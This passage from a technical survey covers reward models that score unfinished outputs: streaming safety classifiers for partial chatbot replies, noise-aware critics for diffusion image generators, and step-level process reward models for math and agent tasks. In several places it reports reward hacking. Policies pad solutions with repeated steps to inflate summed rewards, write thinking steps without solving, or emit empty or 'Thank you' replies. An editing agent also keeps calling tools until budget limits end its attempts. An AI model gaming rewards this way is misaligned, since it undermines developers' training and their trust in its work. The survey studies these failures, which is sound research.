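These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the tests differ. Real traffic is mostly ordinary requests, whereas safety benchmarks contain many harmless replies on dangerous subjects, which are much easier to flag by mistake. A threshold set on one collection of harmless replies also may not suit another. ToRA's threshold, set for a 5% false alarm rate, wrongly flagged 8.3% of harmless replies from a different test set.

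### How much training on prefixes contributes

The strongest evidence comes from a version of ToRA trained only on labels at the end of the text. With a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected 19.9% of harmful replies during streaming. Adding the 128 positions raised this to 83.5% with the same budget, while F1 on complete replies stayed near 81.5. So neither a looser threshold nor a better general ability to recognize harm explains the improvement.

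The extra labels came from another streaming classifier, so ToRA could have benefited from what that classifier had learned as well as from training on prefixes. A single pilot run without the other classifier's onset labels detected 85.0% of harmful replies, but with a median delay of 25 tokens instead of 5. The borrowed labels therefore seem to have sped up detection without increasing the share of harmful replies detected.

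Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison for SentGuard. On WildGuardTest, a set of replies to ordinary and adversarial prompts, a version trained only on full replies caught 61.3% of the harmful ones within two sentences. Adding partial replies to the training data raised this to 88.7%. The team argues that a looser threshold can't explain the gain, because the gain persists at later sentences. But a looser threshold would also catch more harmful replies at those sentences, and the comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates for the version trained only on full replies.

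Classifiers trained on whole replies can make different kinds of errors on prefixes. The full-reply versions of ToRA and SentGuard missed harm or caught it late, while the Qwen2.5 classifiers stopped too many harmless replies. Yu and colleagues also tested two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard models, one for full replies and one for streaming. On all five test sets, the full-reply model caught more harm in the first sentence than the streaming model but stopped more harmless replies. The difference was largest on the team's own StreamSafe data, which include the model's reasoning before its answer. There, the full-reply model stopped 45% of harmless replies and the streaming model stopped 13%.

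A full-reply classifier may still contain useful information about prefixes that doesn't show up in its verdicts. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this information with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. The method selected the features that differed most between complete safe and unsafe examples, then used a weighted sum of those features as a risk score for each token. This required no labels for individual tokens and no retraining of the classifier.

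NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of replies, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming classifier in the test. The lead came from one set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. It was about level on another and 3.4 points behind on the third. This is some evidence that a classifier trained on full replies can learn the information needed to judge a partial reply, even if its usual output reflects that information poorly.

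Fang and colleagues also compared when classifiers stopped 300 harmful replies in which people had marked the first harmful token. NExT-Guard stopped close to the marked points, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the streaming content monitor often stopped earlier, which the team attributes to overreacting to keywords. Stopping early is an error if the goal is to detect where harm begins, but a classifier that predicts harm well should sometimes stop before that point. Since every reply in this test did become harmful, the results can't show whether an early stop was a correct prediction or a reaction to a harmless word. Pairs like those used for HaloGuard 2.0 could help, because a classifier that reacts only to the prompt or to shared vocabulary would also stop the safe reply.

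## Image reward models for finished pictures used during denoising

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by gradually removing the noise, often over 20 to 50 steps. The rough layout appears first and the fine detail last. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers add growing amounts of noise to real pictures and train a network to reverse the process.

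Reward models for pictures usually learn from people's choices between finished ones. They suit best-of-n and training methods that score only the final picture, such as Pref-GRPO. But a developer may also want to drop bad candidates early or reward individual denoising steps, and both require scores for pictures that are still partly noise. As with text prefixes, preferences between finished outputs don't determine those scores. Half-denoised pictures are also less like the training data than half-written answers are, because they may look like static instead of ordinary pictures.

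### Ways to score a noisy picture

The oldest solution is to train the critic on noisy pictures. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol trained an image classifier on pictures at every noise level and used it to steer a generator toward a chosen category, a method called classifier guidance. At each step, the generator moves the noisy picture $x_t$ in a direction that makes it more plausible. Guidance adds a direction that makes the category $y$ more probable:

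$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y\mid x_t)$$

The generator supplies the left term, the classifier supplies the right term, and $s$ sets the guidance strength. Later generators mostly use classifier-free guidance, which compares the generator's own predictions with and without the prompt and so needs no separate critic.

A developer who already has a reward model for finished pictures can instead estimate the finished picture and score the estimate. A noisy picture is a mixture of a clean picture $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, $x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, with known weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$. The generator predicts the noise, so subtracting its prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ and rescaling gives a one-step clean estimate:

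$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\alpha_t}$$

The estimate costs almost nothing, because the generator computes this prediction anyway.

Another option is to build the critic from the generator. Most current generators remove noise in a latent space, a compressed representation that a decoder turns into pixels at the end. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reuses the generator's network, which can already process noisy latents, and trains it to output a preference score. The critic then doesn't need an estimate of the clean image or a decoder, but it only works with generators that share its latent space. A critic built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of version 2.1, which has the same latent space, from 48.6 to 56.0. It lowered the score of SDXL, which has a different latent space,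 from 49.4 to 40.9.

### Why a clean estimate can mislead

Early in denoising, a noisy picture could still become many different finished ones. The generator learns to predict noise by minimizing squared error, and the best prediction under squared error is an average. For a well-trained generator, $\hat x_0$ is therefore the average of all the pictures that could result, weighted by their probabilities. The developer wants to know the average score of those pictures, but the critic returns the score of their average:

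$$r\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\big)\neq\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0)\mid x_t\big]\quad\text{in general}$$

Suppose noisy picture A will become a sharp photograph of a dog, with the dog on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The critic would give either photograph an 8, but it would give their average, which shows two half-transparent dogs, a 2. Noisy picture B is already certain to become a dull photograph that the critic would give a 5.

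| Noisy picture | Possible results | Average final score | Score of the one-step estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog on the left (8) or on the right (8) | 8 | 2 |
| B | Dull photograph (5) | 5 | 5 |

A system that relies on one-step estimates would keep B and discard A, even though A is certain to turn out better. An estimate can also score too high when each possible picture has an ugly flaw in a different place, because averaging the pictures fades all the flaws.

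One-step estimates therefore only partly resemble the finished pictures the critic was trained on. They contain little visible noise, but the early ones are blurry, which finished pictures rarely are. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes one-step estimates as often inaccurate at early steps. Near the end of denoising, few outcomes remain possible, so the problem mostly disappears.

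Using more computation for the estimate also helps. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) uses five denoising steps instead of one to get a sharper picture, then rewards each step of the original run by how much it raised the score. This picture is closer to one possible outcome than to an average of them, so its score may still be unrepresentative if later steps add randomness.

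Blurred estimates of the finished picture may be good enough for coarse decisions. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) scores them with an off-the-shelf reward model, on the grounds that layout and objects are visible very early in denoising. In one setup, it starts eight pictures, keeps four after 16 of 64 steps and two after 32. This takes 256 denoising steps, the same number as generating four complete pictures. Choosing which four of eight unrelated pictures to drop is probably easier for a critic than ranking near-identical versions of one picture, which some training methods require.

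### The same training method with different critics

Of those methods, step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) provides the most direct comparison between a critic for clean pictures and a noise-aware one. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*. At each step, the generator produces four slightly different versions of the next noisy picture. The critic picks the best and the worst as a training pair for a form of direct preference optimization. A randomly chosen version then continues to the next step.

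The critic started as PickScore, a public reward model for finished pictures. Liang and colleagues trained it further on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of human preferences that PickScore had learned from, adding equal noise to both pictures in each pair and keeping the original label. The critic takes a one-step clean estimate and the step number as inputs, so SPO combines noise-aware training with clean estimates. They also ran SPO with the original PickScore, and with a noise-trained critic that didn't receive the step number. The table's columns show four automatic measures of the finished pictures, and higher scores are better.

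| Critic used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.53 | 23.79 | -0.163 | 5.365 |
| PickScore, trained on clean pictures | 20.28 | 23.09 | -0.298 | 5.410 |
| Noise-trained, without the step number | 21.19 | 25.84 | 0.137 | 5.678 |
| Noise-trained, with the step number | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.171 | 5.887 |

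Using PickScore on unfinished pictures made the generator worse on three of the four measures, including PickScore. DDPO and D3PO, two older methods that use PickScore on finished pictures, raised the generator's PickScore to 21.06 and 20.76. They differ from SPO in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the noisy inputs caused the decline.

Noise training accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in PickScore between the clean critic and the full noise-aware one. Both critics learned from the same dataset, so new preference data can't explain the difference, though the extra training may have helped a little. The measures are also learned critics, and PickScore shares its training data with the critics being tested.

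Noise training didn't help at every step. Timesteps run from 0 for a clean picture to 1,000 for nearly pure noise, and SPO skips those above 750. When Liang and colleagues included them, PickScore fell to 19.77, and the model scored below the original on all four measures.

### Critics built from the generator

Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), the training method introduced with the 2025 latent reward model, can use those noisy steps. It uses the same training loss as SPO and trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a critic built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself.

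| Method and timesteps used | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.56 | 42.56 |
| SPO | 21.22 | 40.46 |
| LPO, 0 to 700 | 21.02 | 44.93 |
| LPO, 750 to 950 | 21.54 | 48.28 |
| LPO, 0 to 950 | 21.69 | 48.39 |

The noisiest steps alone give LPO nearly all of its improvement, and without them its PickScore is lower than SPO's. This fits how a picture forms, because the early steps determine which objects appear and where. LPO took 23 hours on an A100 graphics processor, including training the critic, compared with 80 for SPO.

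The comparison with SPO doesn't isolate the critic's design, because LPO also filtered its preference data. A label for two clean pictures may be wrong once both are noisy. If people chose a picture for its fine detail despite a worse match to the prompt, heavy noise hides the detail and leaves the worse match. LPO therefore removed pairs in which the winner scored worse on prompt matching or much worse on aesthetics, keeping about 169,000 of 512,000 pairs. Filtering raised PickScore from 21.49 to 21.69 and GenEval from 45.66 to 48.39. The unfiltered version also beat SPO on both, so filtering doesn't explain the whole lead.

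Accuracy still falls as noise increases. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a latent critic on 1.4 million preference pairs. The critic agreed with people on 74.0% of pairs of clean pictures, 73.0% at timestep 500 and 65.1% at timestep 750. Some of this loss is unavoidable, as with short text prefixes.

Their work also compares using a critic to train the generator with using the same critic to choose among candidates during denoising. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on scores for finished pictures raised its rating on HPSv3, a separate reward model, from 8.95 to 10.07. Training on scores for every denoising step raised it to 10.28. The step scores therefore added little to the final quality, though training converged about 3.5 times faster in computing time. Using the critic to choose the best of six candidates at each step, without training the generator, raised the rating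 to 9.49 and increased the time per picture from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. A comparison with best-of-n at equal computing time would show whether choosing at every step works better than choosing among finished pictures.

Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested critics on matching pictures to prompts in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*. Their training data pair each of 5,007 pictures with its correct prompt and several altered ones, such as a prompt with one color changed. A critic passes a test item if it scores the correct prompt above all the altered ones. Guessing would pass about 15% of the time. Qwen3-VL, a language model that can take images as input, was given noisy pictures decoded into pixels.

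| Critic | Timestep 465 | 602 | 707 | 780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, no further training | 58.4% | 22.7% | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on noisy pictures | 92.2% | 85.1% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| Latent critic | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.8% | 91.0% |

The difference between the two versions of Qwen3-VL overstates the effect of noise training, because the untrained version had never learned this task. A version trained on the same prompts with clean pictures would have been a better control. Comparing the noise-trained Qwen3-VL with the latent critic is more informative, because both trained on noisy versions of the same data. The latent critic was far more accurate at high noise, probably because its network had already learned to process noisy latents.

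A generator trained with the latent critic did better when the earliest latents were made less noisy before scoring. Scoring them directly raised the generator from 18.10 to 20.41 on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. Running a few denoising steps first raised it to 21.44 but took 26% more training time. A run with similar training settings that rewarded only finished pictures, using GenEval's automatic checker, reached 22.70. However, its HPSv3 rating fell from 6.66 to 4.45, while the rating for the latent critic's run rose to 8.07. The two runs used different rewards and applied them at different times, so the better picture quality may not come from scoring intermediate steps.

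### Mismatches that noise training leaves

These noise-aware critics learn from finished pictures with artificial noise added. In use, they judge a generator's partly denoised pictures, which may differ from anything that added noise would usually produce. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) raises this objection to SPO and suggests it as a reason SPO improves texture and lighting more than layout. Another plausible reason is that SPO skips the noisiest steps.

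*LatSearch* (2026), a method for video, trains its critic on latents from the generator's own denoising runs. It labels each latent using the finished video's scores and the latent's similarity to the final latent. The training inputs are therefore closer to those the critic scores in use, but the labels are questionable, because an early latent can look very different from the final one and still already determine the video's layout.

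Finished pictures can be the unfamiliar input for critics built from generators. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a critic in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, mainly to judge finished pictures. During training, they made its predicted preferences less certain as noise increased. For a score gap of 0.2, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring picture is preferred is 92% for clean pictures, 60% at timestep 400 and 55% at timestep 800.

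The critic judged finished pictures best when they had a moderate amount of noise added, roughly timesteps 300 to 700. Even without the adjustment for uncertainty, training at all noise levels gave an average accuracy of 70.7% over four test sets, compared with 64.9% for training only on clean pictures. However, the default test adds noise at timestep 400, so the critic trained only on clean pictures may have lost some accuracy because it was tested on noisy ones.

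## Step scorers trained to predict success, used to check and reward steps

A process reward model, or step scorer, scores each step of a solution, most often in mathematics. It trains on unfinished solutions, so its input has the same form in training and in use, but the meaning of the score changes. Most step scorers learn to predict whether some solver will reach the right answer from a given step. Developers then use the score to check whether the step is correct, or to reward a policy that writes such steps.

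### How continuations become labels

Step scorers can learn from people's verdicts. PRM800K, a public dataset, contains human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition problems. Such labels are expensive because the annotators have to follow difficult mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with an automatic procedure. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they gave a 7-billion-parameter solver a problem and the solution up to that step, and had it finish the solution eight times. A program then compared each final answer $a_i$ with the known answer $a^*$. For $k$ continuations, the step gets one of two labels:

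$$\hat y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a^*],\qquad \hat y^{\text{hard}}=\max_{i}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a^*]$$

A step's soft label is the share of continuations from it that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does. Math-Shepherd trained its critic with hard labels on about 440,000 solutions. In tests, the critic chose among 256 solutions to each problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. In all six comparisons, it beat a verifier trained only on final answers, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points.

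Labeling every step this way takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search for the first error. The solver generates several continuations from the middle of the solution. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half. Otherwise, it moves to the first half. A 16-step solution needs about 32 continuations instead of 128. However, if the solver repairs an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half and misses the error.

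### Success is not the same as correctness

Continuation labels estimate a value function for the solver that wrote the continuations. They don't measure whether the step itself is correct.

| Step | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but the solver usually repairs it | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correct, but the rest of the problem is hard | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

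The soft labels rank the wrong step far above the correct one. Hard labels raise the correct step's score but also mark the wrong step as correct. With $k$ continuations, a step with success rate $p$ gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With eight continuations, a wrong step that the solver repairs 20% of the time has an 83% chance of being labeled correct, while a correct step that leads to success only 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being labeled wrong.

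Sampling more continuations makes the soft label a more precise estimate of the success rate. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* that the sampling error is largest for success rates near 50%. With eight continuations, the standard error is 0.18 at a success rate of 50% and 0.08 at 95%. But even a perfect estimate would give the wrong step in the example a soft label of about 0.75. More continuations would also make hard labels worse in one respect, because with enough of them almost any mistake gets repaired at least once.

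A better solver doesn't remove the problem either. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared continuation labels from four solvers with the labels in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. On problems that a solver rarely solved, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even when continuing from correct steps. On problems that were easy for it, the stronger Qwen solver repaired early errors, so its labels placed the first error too late.

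### Comparing three sources of labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, measures how much the source of the labels matters. The team labeled the same 860,000 solutions both with continuations and by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on each set of labels and two more on public datasets.

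The critics were tested on ProcessBench and in a best-of-8 test. ProcessBench requires a critic to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on fully correct ones. The best-of-8 test measures how often the highest-scoring of eight solutions has the right final answer.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
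|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data. PRM800K differs in its solutions as well as its labels, so the fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which differ only in their labels. The judge's labels gave an F1 score 6.4 points higher overall, though continuation labels did better on the easy problems in GSM8K, 74.0 to 60.9. On olympiad-level problems, the critic trained on the Qwen continuations accepted only 41% of fully correct solutions, against 97% for the critic trained on the judge's labels. A solver that often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps would produce this result.

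The best-of-8 ranking of the last three critics in the table is the reverse of their error-detection ranking, partly because best-of-8 counts only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step passes this test, although a good step checker should mark it down. In ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the critic trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels 3.8%. The gaps in error detection are much better evidence than the best-of-8 differences, which are small. On best-of-8, all four critics also did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

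How a system combines step scores should depend on what the scores mean. In the comparison above, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores of all the steps. That makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct, but a prediction of success already takes the remaining steps into account. If the predicted chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the best estimate for the finished solution is 0.9, while the product is 0.32. Using the last score selected better answers than the product or the minimum with critics trained on continuation labels, but did worse with critics trained on human or model-judged labels. Changing how the scores are combined therefore corrects part of the mismatch without retraining.

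However, using only the last score turns a step checker into an answer checker. Zhang and colleagues found signs that several public step scorers had already shifted toward checking answers. For four of them, the lowest score in a solution fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time. The team attributes this to developers choosing critics by best-of-n accuracy. Continuation labels may also contribute, because the label for a complete solution depends only on whether its answer is right. A 72-billion-parameter reward model for whole solutions scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, above six of the seven public step scorers the team tested.

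### Making the labels measure correctness

Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by keeping only solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. A critic trained on just these solutions, about 40% of the total, matched the critic trained on all the judge's labels. The team then filtered 3 million solutions down to about 1.5 million and trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8. It beat every critic in the table on both tests, so one critic can be good at both detecting errors and selecting answers.

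SCAN cleans continuation labels without a judge. First, it measures how often the solver gets each problem right from scratch, and calls this rate the solver's self-confidence. Correct solutions enter the training data only if the self-confidence is high, because few of those solutions contain hidden errors. For incorrect solutions, again from problems with high enough self-confidence, the solver writes continuations to locate the first error. Steps well before that point count as correct. The last few steps get a softer label, the success rate $c_t$ divided by the self-confidence $SC(q)$:

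$$\hat y_t=\min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\,1\right)$$

If the solver gets a problem right half the time and 3 of 8 continuations succeed after a step, the label is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. Dividing by the solver's success rate on the problem, called its self-confidence, partly removes the effect of its general ability, so a weak solver's labels become more like a strong solver's. The labels can't be used to detect a mistake that the solver always repairs, since the success rate then doesn't fall.

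SCAN raised ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, and even a 1.5-billion-parameter solver produced useful labels. No larger model supplied the corrections, so the gain can't come from a judge's extra knowledge. But some of the gain may come from choosing cleaner solutions, because the method changes the training examples as well as their labels.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses mistakes that later steps repair. A language model reads each successful continuation and checks whether it explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. If all six successful continuations in the earlier example corrected the wrong step, its label would fall from 0.75 to 0. The team then trains a critic, has it score its own training data, and replaces any label that differs greatly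 from the critic's score. Repeating this for several rounds addresses correct steps that got low labels because the solver couldn't finish the solution from them.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Repaired mistakes counted as failures | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, with repeated relabeling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

All three critics used the same 128,000 solutions. The first did worse than the solver's greedy decoding, which was right 72.7% of the time. Counting repairs as failures raised F1 by 13.9 points, which is strong evidence that what the labels meant was part of the problem. The labels are still far from perfect. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both to write and to check the continuations raised their agreement with human labels from 61.0% to 68.2%. Repeated relabeling also carries some risk, since a confidently wrong critic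 can overwrite a correct label.

### From checking steps to adding up rewards

Even a critic that judges steps accurately can fail as a training reward. When a system uses a step scorer to choose among finished solutions, it often rates each solution by its lowest step score, because one mistake can ruin a solution. The usual reinforcement-learning objective instead adds up the rewards for all the steps, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

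| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.1 |
| Three steps at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The sum of the step scores favors the long solution with a probable mistake, while the minimum favors the short solution without one. A policy trained on the sum can also increase its reward by adding harmless steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that policies reached very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps.

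That work proposes two ways to limit the total, called Clip and Delta. Clip caps rewards so that most steps get 0 and only weak ones get a negative reward. If a developer subtracts 0.9 from each score and caps the result at 0, the long solution gets -0.8 and the short one gets 0. Delta rewards the difference between the scores of neighboring steps. The intermediate scores cancel when these differences are added up, so extra steps can't keep raising the total.

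In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to how the sum assigns credit to each step. Their critic, trained on PRM800K's human labels, detected errors fairly well, scoring 57.5 on ProcessBench. In one response from training, the policy wrote three steps about its approach and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing gives each step credit for its own score and all later scores.

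| Step | Content | Critic's score | Credit from the sum | Credit from PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | -0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | -0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | -0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | -0.17 | -0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | -0.53 | -1.07 | -0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | -0.54 | -0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | -0.70 | -1.24 | -0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | -0.22 | -0.54 | -0.08 |
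| 9 | Solving | -0.32 | -0.32 | -0.05 |

With the sum, all three thinking steps get positive credit and every solving step gets negative credit, including the fourth, which the critic scored 0.90. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to write about its approach and less likely to begin the solution. Cheng and colleagues observed this result in a policy that produced thinking steps without solving the problem.

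PURE, their alternative, values a response by its worst step. In practice it multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, only the worst step keeps its reward. The table uses $T = 1$, and the training runs used $T = 0.1$. Every step in the example now gets negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first mistake.

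Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed rewards collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With PURE, the average rose to 49.3. Rewarding correct final answers gave a similar average, 48.3, but PURE needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on competition problems.

These averages come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't include later failures. At step 270, the policy trained only on PURE's process rewards began to produce empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you". Its process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues point out that the critic's score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows it. An empty or polite reply contains no mathematical mistake, so a critic trained to find mistakes is unlikely to score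 it low. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3.

Training on step rewards doesn't always collapse. In Math-Shepherd, step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while rewards from a verifier of final answers raised it to 81.8%. Math-Shepherd set the strength of the KL penalty to 0.04, and PURE set it to 0.001. The rewards had different scales, so these values aren't directly comparable, but a stronger penalty may have kept Math-Shepherd's policy from exploiting the step scores.

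### When every step looks useful

Process rewards can fail even when they are not summed. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B as an agent that edits movie trailers with software tools. Each turn consists of an action and the tool's response. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn three times, and the average was the process reward. The agent also got an outcome reward for the finished edit, based on automatic checks and grades from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

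The team normalized each turn's score against the scores at the same point in other attempts at the task, then added half of the result to the advantage from the outcome reward. Each turn's process credit depended only on the scores for that turn, so the agent couldn't build up a larger total by taking more turns. The process reward still rose throughout training, while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, and 44.1% of its attempts reached a budget limit before finishing.

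Fine Cut, which covers sound and transitions, is the longest of the four task types in the table. It took the untrained agent 87 turns on average.

| Rewards used in training | Average score | Score on Fine Cut | Attempts stopped by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
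| Outcome and process, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

The process reward was useful at first. Even with a fixed weight, it outperformed outcome-only training on Fine Cut, where the untrained agent's attempts mixed many good and bad turns that a single outcome reward treats alike. The best results came from reducing the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, which kept the early gains and removed most of the unfinished attempts.

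The judge's individual verdicts may have been reasonable, since inspecting another frame or checking a cut often helps. But scoring a turn by its apparent usefulness doesn't account for the budget the turn uses. A critic that predicted final success and took the remaining budget as an input would give lower scores as the chance of finishing fell.

### Rewarding progress

Success predictions also have an advantage over correctness scores in search. In beam search, the system extends several partial solutions by one step, keeps the best few and repeats. If two partial solutions are free of mistakes but one is close to the answer and the other has reached a dead end, a success prediction can separate them and a correctness score can't. Sun and colleagues explicitly treat the score as a prediction of success, which makes continuation labels a good match for the task. Their changes to how the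 critic represents sampling error improved best-of-n and beam search by about one to two points.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that a process reward should help the policy reach the right final answer, not measure whether each step is correct, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to get there. But they object to using the chance of success alone, because it mixes the effect of the latest step with how promising the earlier steps were. For example, if one step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% and another raises it from 30% to 50%, a search based on success rates ranks the first step higher, even though it did harm.

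Their remedy is to add a reward for progress, the change in the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Here $Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$ is the chance that a solver $\mu$, called the prover, reaches the right answer after step $a_h$ from the partial solution $s_h$. The full score for a step is $Q^{\pi}+\alpha A^{\mu}$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success and $\alpha$ is the weight on the progress term $A^{\mu}$.

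Scoring steps by progress corrects the ranking in this section's first example. If the wrong step lowered the prover's chance of success from 90% to 75%, its progress is -0.15. If the correct but hard step raised the chance from 5% to 12.5%, its progress is 0.075. The total progress over a solution is the final chance of success minus the initial one, so padding that leaves the chance unchanged adds no reward.

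The prover has to be a different solver from the policy. Ordinary policy-gradient training on final answers already credits steps according to the policy's own progress, so using the policy as its own prover would add nothing. A very weak prover fails from nearly every step and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every step, so neither shows much progress from one step to the next.

One way to build a prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the policy's chance of success on one attempt is $p$, the prover's is $1-(1-p)^K$. For example, $p$ might be 10% after a good step and 2% after a bad one.

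| Attempts allowed | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| 8 | 57% | 15% | 42 points |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2 points |

With eight attempts, the prover distinguishes the two steps far better than the policy alone, but with 200 attempts the difference almost disappears. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Provers helped most when they had more than one attempt but not too many, and some provers weaker than the policy also helped.

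The team trained critics to predict this progress and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Beam search with these critics was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress rewards raised accuracy by over 6% and cut the number of samples needed to about a fifth to a sixth. Earlier automatically labeled step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%.

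*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compared label types on the same 80,000 solutions. Labels that combined the success rate with progress raised the score on PRMBench, a test of detailed error detection, from 38.8 to 49.6, and accuracy on competition problems from 45.4% to 47.2%. Producing these labels required generating 2.4 times as many tokens, because a second solver also had to write continuations.

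The paper's own method measures how much a step raises a language model's probability for the correct answer, then subtracts the average rise for several wrong answers. It needs no continuations. It scored 58.8 on PRMBench while using 2% of the tokens and 16% of the time needed for plain continuation labels. Like progress-based rewards, it favors steps that make the correct answer more likely, so a step that states the right answer without justifying it might still get a high label.

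### Training on pairs of steps

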